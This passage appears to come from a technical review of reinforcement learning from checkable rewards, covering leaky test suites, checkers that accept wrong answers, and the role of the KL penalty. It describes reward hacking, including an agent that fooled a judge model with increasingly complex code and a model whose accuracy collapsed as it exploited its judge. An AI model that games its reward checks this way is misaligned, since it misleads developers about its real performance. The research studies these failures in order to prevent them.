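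Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from the weak tests in a real programming dataset. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing about three tests per task and the other for passing about 100 different ones. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang examined had real bugs. But on new tasks, the model trained with weak tests scored only 0.2 points lower. The model already produced the wrong programs before this training, and their share didn't grow over 400 training steps.

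In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose an explanation for such disagreements. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, these wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted responses. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut their share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%.

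The problems affect one another because they share the same parameters. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on the others, and when the checker rejects it, it becomes less likely. This could explain why Helff's team found more harm than Zhang, since listing trains passes the simple checker on every puzzle, while a buggy program usually passes only on its own task. The size of the effect is uncertain. The ten runs with a shared wrong answer ended between 2% and 56%, and tripling the learning rate raised the share by 60 points.

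Language models used as judges can also be exploited. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which led the judge to accept wrong ones. Adding a check on style solved the problem.

None of this can be detected from a rising reward alone. Suppose a checker's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward rises by 20 points, but true accuracy falls from 54% to 48%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no analysis of the training record alone can detect accepted errors, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. They propose auditing some accepted responses for true correctness and using the results to correct the updates. In a language model experiment, this reversed a fall in accuracy.

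### A penalty for leaving the imitator

Developers often try to limit over-optimisation with a KL penalty that holds the tuned student near the imitator, the student as it was before tuning. If p₀ is the imitator's probability for a response and p is the tuned student's, training maximises

average reward − β × Σ p log(p / p₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier sections used the solution to this problem, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Define

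p* = p₀ × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives reward = β log(p* / p₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

β log Z − β × Σ p log(p / p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the student. The sum in the second term is a KL divergence, which is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the best possible policy.

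With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Imitator's accuracy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 45% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

In the top row, the imitator gives the right answer a probability of 0.001. Raising that to 96% moves the student about 6.4 nats from the imitator. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this move is 0.64 points, which the reward for a right answer outweighs. At β = 0.5, the penalty is 3.2 points, more than the reward for any answer, so the best policy is still wrong more than 99% of the time. Dymetman points out that the same β therefore has very different effects with different imitators.

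Even at β = 0.1, training can reach the optimum only after it samples an answer that the imitator writes once in a thousand attempts. The reward gives GRPO no signal until a group of rollouts contains such an answer.

### What staying close protects

The penalty can block an exploit that the imitator almost never writes. Suppose half the imitator's responses are good, with a reward of 1, and almost all the rest are poor, with a reward of 0. One in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 3, although it is useless. The penalised optimum is then:

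| β | Good | Poor | Exploit | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.001% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 0.6% | 4% | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | almost none | 99.9% | 3.00 |

A strong penalty for departing from the imitator prevents the exploit but leaves many of the imitator's poor responses. Weakening the penalty first removes those responses, then lets the exploit take over, and the measured reward rises throughout. The penalty depends only on how unlikely the imitator was to write a response, so it discourages a rare right answer as much as an equally rare exploit.

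The penalty gives no such protection against errors that earn the same reward as right answers. Suppose an imitator is right 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 5% of the time. Both kinds of answer earn a reward of 1, so the ratio of right answers to accepted wrong ones stays at four to one for every β. As β approaches zero, the student passes the checker every time but is wrong in 20% of its responses. Li and colleagues use this ideal case as their baseline, and their experiments show that real training can produce a higher or lower share of wrong answers.

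### Keeping the penalty or dropping it

Many recent methods for checkable rewards have no KL penalty, including *DAPO* (2025), *UloRL* (2025) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026). One argument for dropping it is that a student learning to write long solutions has to move far from its starting point. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a stronger penalty delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

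Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty gave no benefit beyond what stopping early would have given. At any given KL from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

An overconfident imitator can also make later tuning harder. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied imitators that became nearly certain of one action in situations far from the expert's. The penalty for any other action then became enormous, which made later learning slow and unstable. Training a language model for a long time to imitate a fixed set of solutions might cause similar trouble, since it can make the model very confident.

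By contrast, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a penalty kept training stable and the student's outputs varied, especially when the student could already write coherent solutions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results: the penalty preserves useful variety when the starting model is capable but holds back learning when it is weak. The accuracy table above shows the same pattern. At β = 0.5, an imitator that starts at 50% accuracy can reach 88%, but one that starts at 0.1% can reach only 0.7%.

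Even with a penalty, variety can disappear if the student can't represent the ideal policy. Dymetman tested this on three-symbol sequences, nine of which were valid, using a model too simple to learn the validity rule exactly. At β = 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on a single valid sequence. *ARMOR* (2026) found a related problem in language models, where strengthening the penalty greatly reduced the reverse KL from the starting model but lowered the forward KL much more slowly. This suggests that the student was still abandoning some of its earlier ways of solving problems.

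A compromise is to periodically replace the imitator in the penalty with a recent copy of the student, as *Scaling Up RL* does. If each round reached its optimum, five rounds at β = 0.5 would take the student in the top row from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and then 96%, which is where one round at β = 0.1 would also take it. But the odds of an exploit would compound in the same way.

The case for dropping the KL penalty is weaker when the reward comes from a learned model or a judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a language model as the judge. The small model's true accuracy collapsed as it learned to exploit the judge, even though the judge had the correct answers. Their alternative to the KL penalty steers training away from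 policies whose reward changes sharply with small changes in the parameters, on the theory that sharp peaks often come from errors in the reward. This prevented the collapse and did better than a KL penalty across their experiments, but their proof doesn't cover language models or errors that form broad, flat peaks.

Developers can also repair the metric, but it matters which errors they fix. Li and colleagues compared two fixes to their checker that removed equally many errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. They recommend first removing the wrong answers that the model already tends to give on many problems.
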